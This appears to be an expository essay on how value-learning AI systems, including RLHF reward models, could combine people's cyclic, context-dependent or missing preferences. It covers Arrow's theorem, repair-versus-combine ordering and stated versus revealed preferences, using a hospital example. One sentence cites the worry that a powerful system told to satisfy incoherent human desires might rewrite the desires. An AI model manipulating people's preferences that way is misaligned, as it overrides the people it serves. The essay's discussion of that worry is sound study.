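# How a value-learning system could combine people's preferences when those preferences are cyclic, dependent on context, or missing

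## What must a system decide before it can combine people's preferences?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence, such as answers, ratings and choices, and then act on it, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. A system that serves more than one person also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, choice or policy. Most results in social choice theory, the study of such rules, assume that people's preferences are consistent, complete and known to whoever combines them, but this will be true of few of the people a value-learning system serves.

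Before a system can combine people's preferences, someone has to decide how to treat preferences that are inconsistent or missing. Suppose that an AI system runs a hospital. It draws up rotas, assigns beds and spends the budget, and its owners want it to do all this as patients and staff would wish. Patients and staff disagree with one another, and one person's own preferences can also conflict. A patient asks for quiet and then picks the bed beside the nurses' station. A nurse prefers days to nights, nights to weekends, and weekends to days. A surgeon prefers one of two visiting timetables, then switches to the other when someone adds a third to the list. Nobody on any ward has a view on whether a machine should tell a family that a relative has died.

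### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular agent rates one thing above another. An agent who rates two things equally is indifferent between them.

A person's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Where neither holds, there is a gap. A gap differs from indifference in how the person responds to a small improvement in one option. If a patient is indifferent between two wards, a free newspaper on one of them should make the patient prefer that ward, but if the patient cannot compare the wards, the newspaper may change nothing. The encyclopedia entry sorts gaps by how they might close. Some would close in exactly one way, given more information or reflection.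 Others could close in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. A few may never close, because the options have no common measure; the entry's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Preferences that form a circle, like the nurse's preferences about shifts, break this condition and are called cyclic.

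A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. In its weakest form, called ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 represent the same preferences. Even this form requires completeness and transitivity. No utility function can represent the nurse's preferences, because the number for days would have to be higher than the number for nights, which would have to be higher than the number for weekends, which would have to be higher than the number for days. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient. If preferences are transitive but some are missing, one can still assign higher numbers to preferred options, but a higher number no longer always means that the person prefers that option.

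Cardinal utility adds information about how much. The standard way to get it, which Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined, uses gambles. Put a patient's best option at 1 and worst at 0. If the patient is indifferent between a middle option for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middle option gets 0.7. For such numbers to predict choices among other gambles, the patient must also satisfy the independence axiom: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the patient prefers. In symbols, for gambles L, M and N and any probability p above zero, L is preferable to M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is preferable to pM + (1 − p)N. (A technical continuity condition completes the set.)

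Even cardinal utilities don't show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's, which matters a great deal for a hospital. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a patient's 0.7 and a surgeon's 0.7 don't necessarily represent equally strong preferences. Relating the two scales requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of how strong one person's preference is relative to another's. John Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities, which a later section covers, needs everyone's preferences to satisfy the independence axiom before the question of how to weight different people arises.

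### Consistent people, inconsistent group

Now let everyone be consistent. The hospital can afford one improvement, and three people rank the candidates.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | single rooms | night nurses | operating theatre |
| Nurse | night nurses | operating theatre | single rooms |
| Surgeon | operating theatre | single rooms | night nurses |

Of the three people, two prefer single rooms to night nurses, two prefer night nurses to the operating theatre, and two prefer the theatre to single rooms. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whichever option the system chooses, two of the three people would have preferred another.

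Kenneth Arrow asked whether some rule other than majority voting could do better, and laid down conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet:

- It gives an answer for every possible set of individual rankings.
- The answer is itself a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B. This is Arrow's version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
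- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever anyone else thinks.

In the early 1950s Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are three or more options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the usual response is to relax the fourth condition and let third options have some influence. This allows many rules, which can produce different winners. In the paper's example, each of three options wins under a different respectable rule. There are 23 voters: four rank the options A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, puts C first with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest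 first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and finds a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It discards the narrowest victory, A's one-vote win over B, and puts B first.

Arrow's theorem assumes that every individual has a complete and transitive ranking, so the problem it describes arises even when each person's preferences are consistent. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. A rule that also uses strengths of preference, measured on a scale common to everyone, falls outside the theorem, but it requires comparing those strengths between people.

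### Where the question came from

People working on AI first met this problem when thinking about a system far more powerful than any that existed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a system should act on roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, wherever those wishes agree. He called inconsistency within a person "muddle", as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Muddle would reduce the weight of a wish, so a faint, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Later in the essay, he made these weighting rules optional because he did not want to build compromise into the starting point.

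Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that no world can satisfy incoherent preferences, so a powerful system told to satisfy human desires might find it easier to rewrite the desires. They hoped that extrapolation would resolve the contradictions within each person, but said nobody knew which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to start from, or how far the results would converge. Luke Muehlhauser's list of open problems, *So You Want to Save the World*, took up Daniel Dewey's 2011 notion of "value learners", agents that learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the outset, and asked how anyone could construct such a function for humans, who do not seem to have one. In *Preferences*, a thesis outline from the same period, Aron Vallinder, then a student at Lund, distinguished elicitation (finding out what people prefer now),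 extrapolation (working out what they would prefer with full information) and aggregation. He also planned to ask whether any one aggregation procedure would suit every method of extrapolation. This matters because an extrapolation method that leaves people close to agreement leaves fewer conflicts for the aggregation procedure to resolve.

The problem became common with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a question about South Africa's president. The annotator preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that politics changes to one that only named Jacob Zuma. A reward model then learns to score answers so that the scores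 predict the annotators' choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer, to earn high scores without moving too far from where it began.

The method described above combines many annotators' judgments into one score, although the description doesn't mention voting. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Where the conflicts are real, fitting the reward model aggregates preferences, whether or not its designers think of it that way. After a workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues (2024)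 had already argued that developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately, drawing on social choice theory, which has catalogued how such rules fail. They expected this to bring fairer systems, better answers to factual questions, and wider acceptance.

### The choices nobody can skip

Baum (2020) divides the design of a system that combines people's preferences into decisions about standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). He concludes that the ethical basis for deferring to "society's view" is weak, because society has no single view until someone has made those decisions. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is equally true of every election, so the decisions themselves need to be justified. When preferences are inconsistent or missing, measurement includes deciding what counts as a preference and how to handle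 contradictions and gaps.

A system must decide whether to count stated preferences (what people say), revealed preferences (what an observer infers from their choices) or idealised preferences (what they would want with more information, time or clearer thought). These can differ even in experts. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, cites studies in which doctors' prescribing shifts through the day as they tire. A hospital system that learned from late-afternoon prescriptions would learn the effects of tiredness as well as the doctors' medical judgement.

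Contradictory preferences can be interpreted in several ways. An engineer can treat the contradictions as random errors around a true utility function, and Muehlhauser and Helm credit Nielsen and Jensen (2004) with the first practical algorithms based on that assumption. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves preferred to attribute the contradictions to competing deliberate and habitual valuation systems in the brain, and suggested that the deliberate system might contain a consistent utility function that behaviour hides. That was a conjecture from early neuroscience, and even if it is right, someone must still argue that the deliberate system should override the habitual one. The contradictions may also be part of what the person values, in which case removing them loses some of what the person values.

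When a preference is missing, the system must ask the person, predict the answer, treat the gap as indifference, or leave it open and hold back. Treating gaps as indifference can make transitive preferences intransitive. Suppose a patient prefers ward A to ward C but cannot compare either of them with ward B. If the system records both gaps as ties, the patient is now listed as indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but as preferring A to C, which violates transitivity. Which treatment makes sense depends on the kind of gap. Prediction suits a gap that the person would close in only one way on reflection. It is much harder to defend when reflection could lead to several answers, because the system would then be choosing for the person.

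The system must also decide how much weight to give each person's preferences. Giving everyone one vote is one weighting, and counting stronger preferences for more is another. RLHF contains weights that perhaps nobody chose. In a pooled dataset, an annotator who marks a thousand comparisons has ten times the influence of one who marks a hundred. RLHF also contains hidden weights between values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends separate training pipelines for separate qualities. It answers the objection that someone must then settle conflicts between them by arguing that a single reward signal already contains an implicit weighting.

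### Four kinds of dependence

Preferences can also fail to be "independent", a word that covers several unrelated conditions. A person's preferences can violate any one of these conditions and still satisfy the rest.

Under the independence axiom, a person's preference between two gambles should not change when the same chance of the same outcome is added to both. Consider a patient who prefers a treatment with a modest, certain benefit to a riskier one with a larger benefit. If a shortage leaves only a one-in-ten chance of getting either treatment, the patient switches to the riskier one. This violates the axiom, because the added nine-in-ten chance of getting nothing is the same for both treatments. A system that measures this patient's utilities with one set of gambles will mispredict the patient's choices among others.

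A person's choices can also depend on the menu of available options. If they don't, someone who picks X from a long list will still pick X after the options they didn't choose are removed. The encyclopedia entry *Preferences* describes a polite dinner guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is nothing, but takes it if there is also an orange. Her choices make sense because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. Economists call menu independence the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is also the name of Arrow's condition, so the two are easy to confuse. Arrow's condition restricts the rule for combining people's preferences, while menu independence concerns one person's choices.

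A person's preference on one issue can depend on the outcome of another. A patient may want night visitors only if they get a single room. *Aggregation* calls preferences separable when wanting an item does not depend on which other items come with it. If preferences are separable, the hospital can ask people about each issue separately. Otherwise it has to ask about combinations, and ten yes-or-no issues have 1,024 combinations. The chapter notes that annotators face the same problem when making an answer more helpful also makes it riskier.

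Finally, the system must decide which of people's preferences about others to count. Philosophers call these preferences external, and some computer scientists call them nosy. For example, a nurse may want patients not to smoke on the balcony, and a visitor may want nobody to be able to get bomb-making instructions from the hospital's chatbot. Counting every such preference would give people a say in each other's private lives, but ignoring them all would discard most of people's views about safety.

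### Repair first or combine first

Designers who have chosen how to repair cyclic preferences and how to combine consistent ones still have to decide which to do first, and the order can change the result.

In another version of the example with three improvements, the patient and the nurse each have cyclic preferences. Both prefer single rooms to night nurses, night nurses to the theatre, and the theatre to single rooms. For both, the preference for single rooms over night nurses is the weakest of the three. The surgeon ranks single rooms first, night nurses second and the theatre third. The system repairs any cycle by dropping its weakest preference, and it combines people's preferences by majority vote on each pair.

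If the system repairs each person's preferences before combining them, the patient and the nurse each lose their faint preference for single rooms over night nurses. Both then rank night nurses first, the theatre second and single rooms third. They outvote the surgeon, and the hospital hires night nurses. If the system combines first, single rooms beat night nurses by three votes to none, night nurses beat the theatre by three to none, and the theatre beats single rooms by two to one. The system drops that last result because it has the weakest support in the group's cycle, and the hospital builds single rooms. Repairing first led to night nurses even though all three people had said they preferred single rooms to night nurses.

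Both orders are defensible. Repair-first takes into account how firmly each person held each preference, which a vote count ignores. Combine-first preserves the one point on which everyone agreed. Repair-first is better if the weak preferences were mistakes, but if they were sincere, it overrode a unanimous preference just to remove inconsistencies.

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons before it removes any cycles. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for annotators' different use of rating scales, observes that this discards the record of who said what, so the fitted model describes an average rater who may match no actual one. Fitting the reward model then removes cycles, because it gives each option a single score and single scores cannot form a cycle. In the first majority cycle, each option beats the next with probability two thirds. To reproduce this, a Bradley–Terry model would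 need three score differences of ln 2, about 0.69, all in the same direction around the cycle, but differences around a cycle always sum to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three options the same score, which hides the disagreement.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce each comparison to its majority label before fitting. This step can change the ranking. Pooled fitting ranks options by their Borda scores, as a later section explains, while using majority labels first ranks them by the number of pairwise contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. For the 23 voters above, with every pair compared equally often, pooled fitting puts C first. With majority labels, each option wins one contest and all three tie.

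Early proposals for powerful AI differed in the same way. The kind of extrapolation Muehlhauser and Helm favoured starts with the contradictions inside each person, in the hope that less conflict will then remain between people. Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, proposed taking people's goals and beliefs as they are, contradictions included, and searching for one set that is consistent, compact, supported by evidence and as similar as possible on average to everyone's. His practical reason was that, in experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program, repairing an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time sometimes led to a set very far from the original, even when a consistent set lay close by. He offers this result only as an anecdote, and a program's beliefs are not human values, but it is a reason to be cautious about piecemeal repair in either order.

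In some special cases, the order of repair and combination makes no difference. Suppose each person gives a number for how strongly they prefer one option to the other in every pair. Repair could then score each option by its average margin over the others, and combination could average those scores across people. Because both steps are averages, they give the same result in either order. However, this method requires the numbers to mean the same thing for different people, and it makes each option's score depend on which others are on the list.

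A similar problem arises with beliefs. A decision-maker who relies on several experts can let each expert update on some news and then combine their opinions, or combine first and update afterwards. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) shows that the two orders can lead to different choices. It also proves that, in a classic model of choice under uncertainty, the independence axiom is characterised by the requirement that the order should not matter whenever the experts agree on how likely the news was. In that model, a decision-maker who gives up independence across gambles therefore can't always ignore the order, even when the experts agree on this.

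## Should the system count what people say or what they choose?

A system needs a record of what each person prefers before it can repair or combine those preferences. The patient who asked for quiet and then picked the bed beside the nurses' station gave conflicting evidence. If the hospital's system goes by the request, it moves the patient to the far end of the ward, whereas if it goes by the choice, it leaves the patient there and might send the next person who asks for quiet to the same spot.

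### The case for watching what people do

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists should work from choices, which anyone can observe, instead of guessing at feelings. A shopper who could afford either tea or coffee and buys tea has revealed a preference for tea. People also have less reason to fake a choice than an answer, because a shopper who only pretends to prefer tea has to give up the coffee. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on behavioural economics, describes this approach as settled before the 1980s. Economists assumed that preferences were complete, consistent, unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation and revealed in choice, and they measured a person's welfare by those preferences.

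AI researchers adopted much of this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behavior to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Many recommender systems are likewise built on the assumption that users find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks the theory is untenable, mainly because people's choices depend on their beliefs. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) points out that someone who prefers X may still take Y because they wrongly think X is unavailable. The patient, for example, may have thought somebody had already claimed the quiet bed. Hausman argues that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. He adds that people have preferences about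 things they never get to choose, such as what another player does in a game. Patients care how the surgeon operates, for example, but a record of their choices contains no information about that preference.

Even if a system knew a person's beliefs, it might not be clear what their choices reveal. Amartya Sen complained in 1977 that economists used "preference" both for what a person chooses and for what makes that person better off. A nurse who takes the Christmas shift so that a colleague can be with their children has chosen the shift but is worse off for it. Hausman rejects both meanings and defines a preference as an overall ranking that takes in everything the person cares about, including moral commitments. By that definition, the nurse prefers to work at Christmas. A system designed to satisfy preferences in Hausman's sense should give the nurse the shift, while one designed to make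 the nurse better off perhaps shouldn't.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, similarly distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects are spread over time. All five occur in hospitals, so choices alone are an especially poor guide to patients' interests there. Patients stay on the default meal plan, sign forms they can't follow, face their first operation, ask for the drug they saw advertised, and go outside to smoke.

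### One behaviour, many possible minds

To learn what someone wants from what they do, a system has to infer a state of mind from behaviour, and many states of mind produce the same behaviour. *Aggregation*, the Stanford textbook chapter, calls this the inversion problem. Its example is a smart pantry whose owner eats Doritos whenever they are available. The pantry infers that the owner prefers Doritos, although the owner may prefer healthier food and eat the crisps out of habit when they are within reach. If the pantry then orders more Doritos, the owner will probably eat those too, and the pantry will count this as further evidence of the preference.

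Better data can solve part of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to construct a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly. It scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under the usual model of noisy choice, a simulated person with these scores behaves exactly like the real one. But the scores only restate the behaviour, and other reward functions that fit just as well can predict different behaviour when circumstances change. An experimenter may therefore be able to rule some of them out by changing the circumstances and observing what the person does.

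Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no such experiment can remove. They suppose that the system already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so that it has nothing left to observe. Call this complete pattern of behaviour π. The person has a reward function R, which represents their goals, and a "planner" p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The system knows that p(R) = π, and it wants R. But any reward function whatever will fit, provided the system pairs it with a suitable planner. Three of the possible pairs, applied to the Doritos eater, look like this:

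| Reading | What the person wants | How the person acts | What a helpful pantry would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Exactly what they do: 1 for the action they take, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest score | Order more |
| Anti-rational | To avoid what they do: −1 for the action they take, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the lowest score | Throw them out |
| Indifferent | Nothing: 0 for every action | Follows a fixed pattern, whatever the scores | Anything at all |

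All three readings predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct. When combining people's preferences, the system would count this person's vote for the wrong side on the second reading and would not count the person on the third.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit their data, barely helps to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of it. Any pair that fits can generate π with hardly any extra code, by applying the planner to the goals, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The three pairs in the table are close to this minimum because they need only π and a few more lines. Any sensible account of a person also has an opposite, in which the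 person has the reverse goals and a planner that reverses whatever goals it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only about two minus signs longer.

The last step of the argument is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify the size of every bias. They cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this step as a conjecture, which is open to doubt. Human behaviour is complicated, and a complicated account of goals and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. A search for the simplest explanation could then find the right one, or one close to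 it. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the right explanation were the simplest, the theory that the person wants the reverse of everything would be almost as simple, so a preference for simplicity would give little protection against choosing it.

They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what mistakes they tend to make. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but people constantly make them about one another and often agree.

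Most preference learning already assumes something about how people's choices relate to what they want. In the standard model of noisy choice, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person approaches perfect choice. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, which is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Researchers avoid it by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people are more likely to choose what they want, and few people would dispute that assumption.

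The model also implies that choices between two options depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, which causes more trouble when a system combines people's preferences. Suppose a nurse picks the day shift over the night shift 88% of the time. The nurse may care a little and choose carefully (β = 2, a difference of 1) or care twice as much and choose carelessly (β = 1, a difference of 2). A system that assumes the same β for everybody and adds up utilities will accidentally make an interpersonal comparison, treating careful choosers as people with strong feelings.

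### Can limits on thinking explain the errors?

The noisy-choice model also assumes that errors are random. Someone who smokes every day but wants to stop makes the same error every day, so the model will infer a strong preference for smoking. Researchers could add known biases to the model, but they would miss any that psychologists haven't found yet.

A more systematic approach treats people as resource-rational, which *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) explains as thinking and acting rationally within limits on time, memory and attention. Someone in a hurry, for example, may act from habit because it takes less time than planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building this into the system's starting assumptions, so that it expects the mistakes a sensible person with limited resources would make and gives more weight to decisions people spent longer on.

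*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) applies this to failed plans. It models a person as a planner who looks a limited distance ahead, acts on a partial plan, then plans again. Suppose a visitor walks down a long corridor to a ward whose door is locked. A system that allows for short-sighted planning can infer that the visitor wanted to reach the ward, while one that assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the visitor only wanted to reach the door. *More Than Irrational* (2025) extends the approach to people with limited memory, which earlier models had mostly left out.

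Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say such assumptions "may avoid" Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and they seem right to hedge. Resource rationality rules out the anti-rational reading, since nobody short of time would spend it searching for the worst option. It also rules out the indifferent reading, on which people use their resources for nothing. But it doesn't obviously rule out the reading on which people want to do exactly what they do, because such people make no errors that need explaining. To exclude that reading, a system also needs assumptions about which goals are plausible.

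Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea. They thought it extremely difficult in practice, and they objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection applies to theories in which biases served our ancestors well, but much less to a model of one visitor with ten minutes to find a ward. Resource rationality gives the system a way forward, but it is itself a normative assumption, so using it means accepting their main point that the system needs something besides behaviour as input.

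Another complication is that people improve with experience, so a nurse in the first week on a ward makes choices that the same nurse would not make a year later. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches someone who is still learning to pursue their goals well. It considers a learner whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero and another who converges on noisy-rational choice. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

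### The case for asking

Asking people is the obvious way to learn what their behaviour leaves out. The patient can explain that the quiet bed looked taken, and the smoker can say that they want to stop. People can also talk about things they will never choose between, give reasons, and take time to think, which brings their answers closer to idealised preferences. But talking is behaviour too, and an anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what they meant, so asking relies on the modest assumption that people mostly mean what they say. Even when that assumption holds, answers can mislead in several well-documented ways.

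The best-measured gap between what people say and what they choose is hypothetical bias, the tendency to say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. Estimates of its size vary widely. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put it at 21% on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which pools 462 observations from 87 valuation studies, finds that people overstate by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 50 papers with 159 comparisons and finds hypothetical values 3.2 times the actual ones. The kind of good probably accounts for some of the spread, since people have more practice pricing a kettle than a cleaner river. Extreme results are also common, and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* criticizes some researchers for removing them arbitrarily.

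Schmidt and Bijmolt find that people overstate what they would pay by more for expensive products and specialty goods, so a survey would bias the hospital towards the costlier improvements. If everyone instead doubled every figure, the hospital could still rank its options correctly, though it would overestimate how many were worth their cost. Schmidt and Bijmolt also find, contrary to conventional wisdom, that indirect methods overestimate what people would pay by more than asking them directly.

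People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another, then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* notes that researchers have since produced such reversals predictably by changing the task, the wording or the other options offered. If a system has only people's answers to learn from, whoever writes the questionnaire has some control over the result.

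### Answers given for effect

People may also misreport on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three evaluators who rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6. If the system takes the average, honest ratings give 5. The first evaluator, who would like the result to be 3, can report 0 instead and pull the average down to 4. (To get all the way to 3 would take a rating of −3, which the scale doesn't allow.)

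The trick fails if the system takes the median, the middle rating. The median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and it stays 6 if the first evaluator reports 0 or any other number instead of 3. More generally, nobody can bring the median closer to their own true rating by misreporting it, so people who care only about that distance have no reason to lie.

The drawback of this protection is that the median ignores how far below 6 the first evaluator's rating lies, so a mild reservation and a horrified objection both have no effect here. The protection also works only when the options lie along a single scale. Conitzer and colleagues note that, in general, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards insincere votes. Voters who don't know how others will vote may find this harder to exploit, but Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on that ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security.

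People can behave strategically when they make choices as well as when they answer surveys. *Aggregation* lists strategic behaviour among the reasons why choices fail to reveal preferences. Samuelson's shopper had to pay for the tea, but a click takes about as little effort as ticking a box on a form, and once people know that a system learns from their clicks, they can click to influence what it learns.

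### What happens when researchers compare the two

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI model acts better on someone's behalf when given their past choices or their written instructions. Their 267 subjects each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and later made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices correctly when given a subject's earlier choices, and 71% when given the instructions instead. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions.

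The instructions did worse largely because people found them hard to write. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write them instead, the gap in accuracy disappeared. Although choices worked better on average, they did so for only about half the subjects. Instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two methods did equally well for the rest. When the subjects had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, they picked the better one about half the time, so letting each person choose how the system learns about them may not help much.

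The test favours choices, however, because it treats later choices as the correct answer. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, an agent gains a point by copying it and loses one by following the person's considered instructions. The experiment shows that earlier choices predict later ones slightly better than instructions do, but not whether people would be happier with the outcomes.

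In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) with 806 users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking, so in effect it served revealed preferences. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

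Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), and its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 each). After reading the political tweets, users felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). They rated the engagement feed's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so users' behaviour favoured the feed whose political tweets they rated lower.

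In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from what users said they wanted. For each user, they scored roughly twenty tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier than the engagement feed and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

It also showed users fewer tweets from their political opponents, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in partisanship. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users' feelings about their own side did not differ significantly between the two feeds. The feed users asked for was more pleasant, but it may also have confirmed more of what they already believed.

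The new feed was a reordering of twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, and nobody used it. A real feed could draw on millions of tweets and might find civil opponents whom users would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users at large. Still, the result complicates the idea that people's answers reflect their better judgement while their clicks reflect their biases. Earlier work on Facebook supported that idea, because ranking by engagement showed people more of their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for politics and suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

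### Using both

Since choices and answers go wrong in different ways, a system can use one to check the other. Platforms have vast records of behaviour but few survey answers, so one approach uses the answers to decide which behaviour to trust. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this by counting passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and predicts what users say they value. For example, if people who linger on car crashes say they don't want to see them, the system stops counting that lingering.

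Another approach is to look for behaviour that reflects more thought. Agarwal and colleagues, whose work the Twitter paper also discusses, model when users return to a platform. They assume that a return visit is a better sign of what users value on reflection than a click is. This requires no survey, but people also return out of habit.

Designers can also improve the conditions under which people choose. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* describes six approaches to normative preferences, and three of them do this: active decisions, in which people must choose instead of accepting a default; asymptotic choice, which uses what people choose once they have experience; and informed preferences. The other three are structural estimation, which models preferences and errors together; aggregated revealed preferences; and reported preferences. A hospital could easily require patients to choose a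 meal plan. But it can't wait for patients to gain experience with heart surgery, so there the system would have to rely on informed patients and on what they say.

The first approach looks most useful for a system that serves many people, because a small number of careful answers can correct a large amount of behavioural data. But comparing the two sources only exposes errors that they don't share. If users both click on and ask for tweets from their own side, no weighting of clicks and answers will bring back tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues also broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and no longer increased exposure to the user's own side. That may well be an improvement, but it came from a tie-break that the designers chose and the users hadn't asked for.

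Conitzer and colleagues raise the same worry about any attempt to correct feedback for human quirks. The "true" values behind the quirks may not exist, a correction may remove real information, and someone could use corrections to discard inconvenient feedback. Keeping the original answers and choices beside the corrected version is a sensible precaution, because it lets other people see what the system changed.

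### Which kind of evidence are RLHF labels?

Researchers differ on whether human feedback counts as stated or revealed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count direct comparisons between options, the usual labels in RLHF, as stated preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) treats ratings of AI responses as revealed preferences and contrasts them with what the same people say in a survey.

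Labels are better classed as stated preferences, because an annotator who marks one answer as better usually doesn't have to live with it. The annotator loses nothing by answering insincerely and may never have needed an answer to the question. Many annotators don't report a preference of their own. Conitzer and colleagues describe how developers ask people which output best meets a criterion, such as being helpful, and then call the resulting judgements preferences. Yet developers train the reward model as if the labels were choices, using the same noisy-choice formula that economists apply to shoppers.

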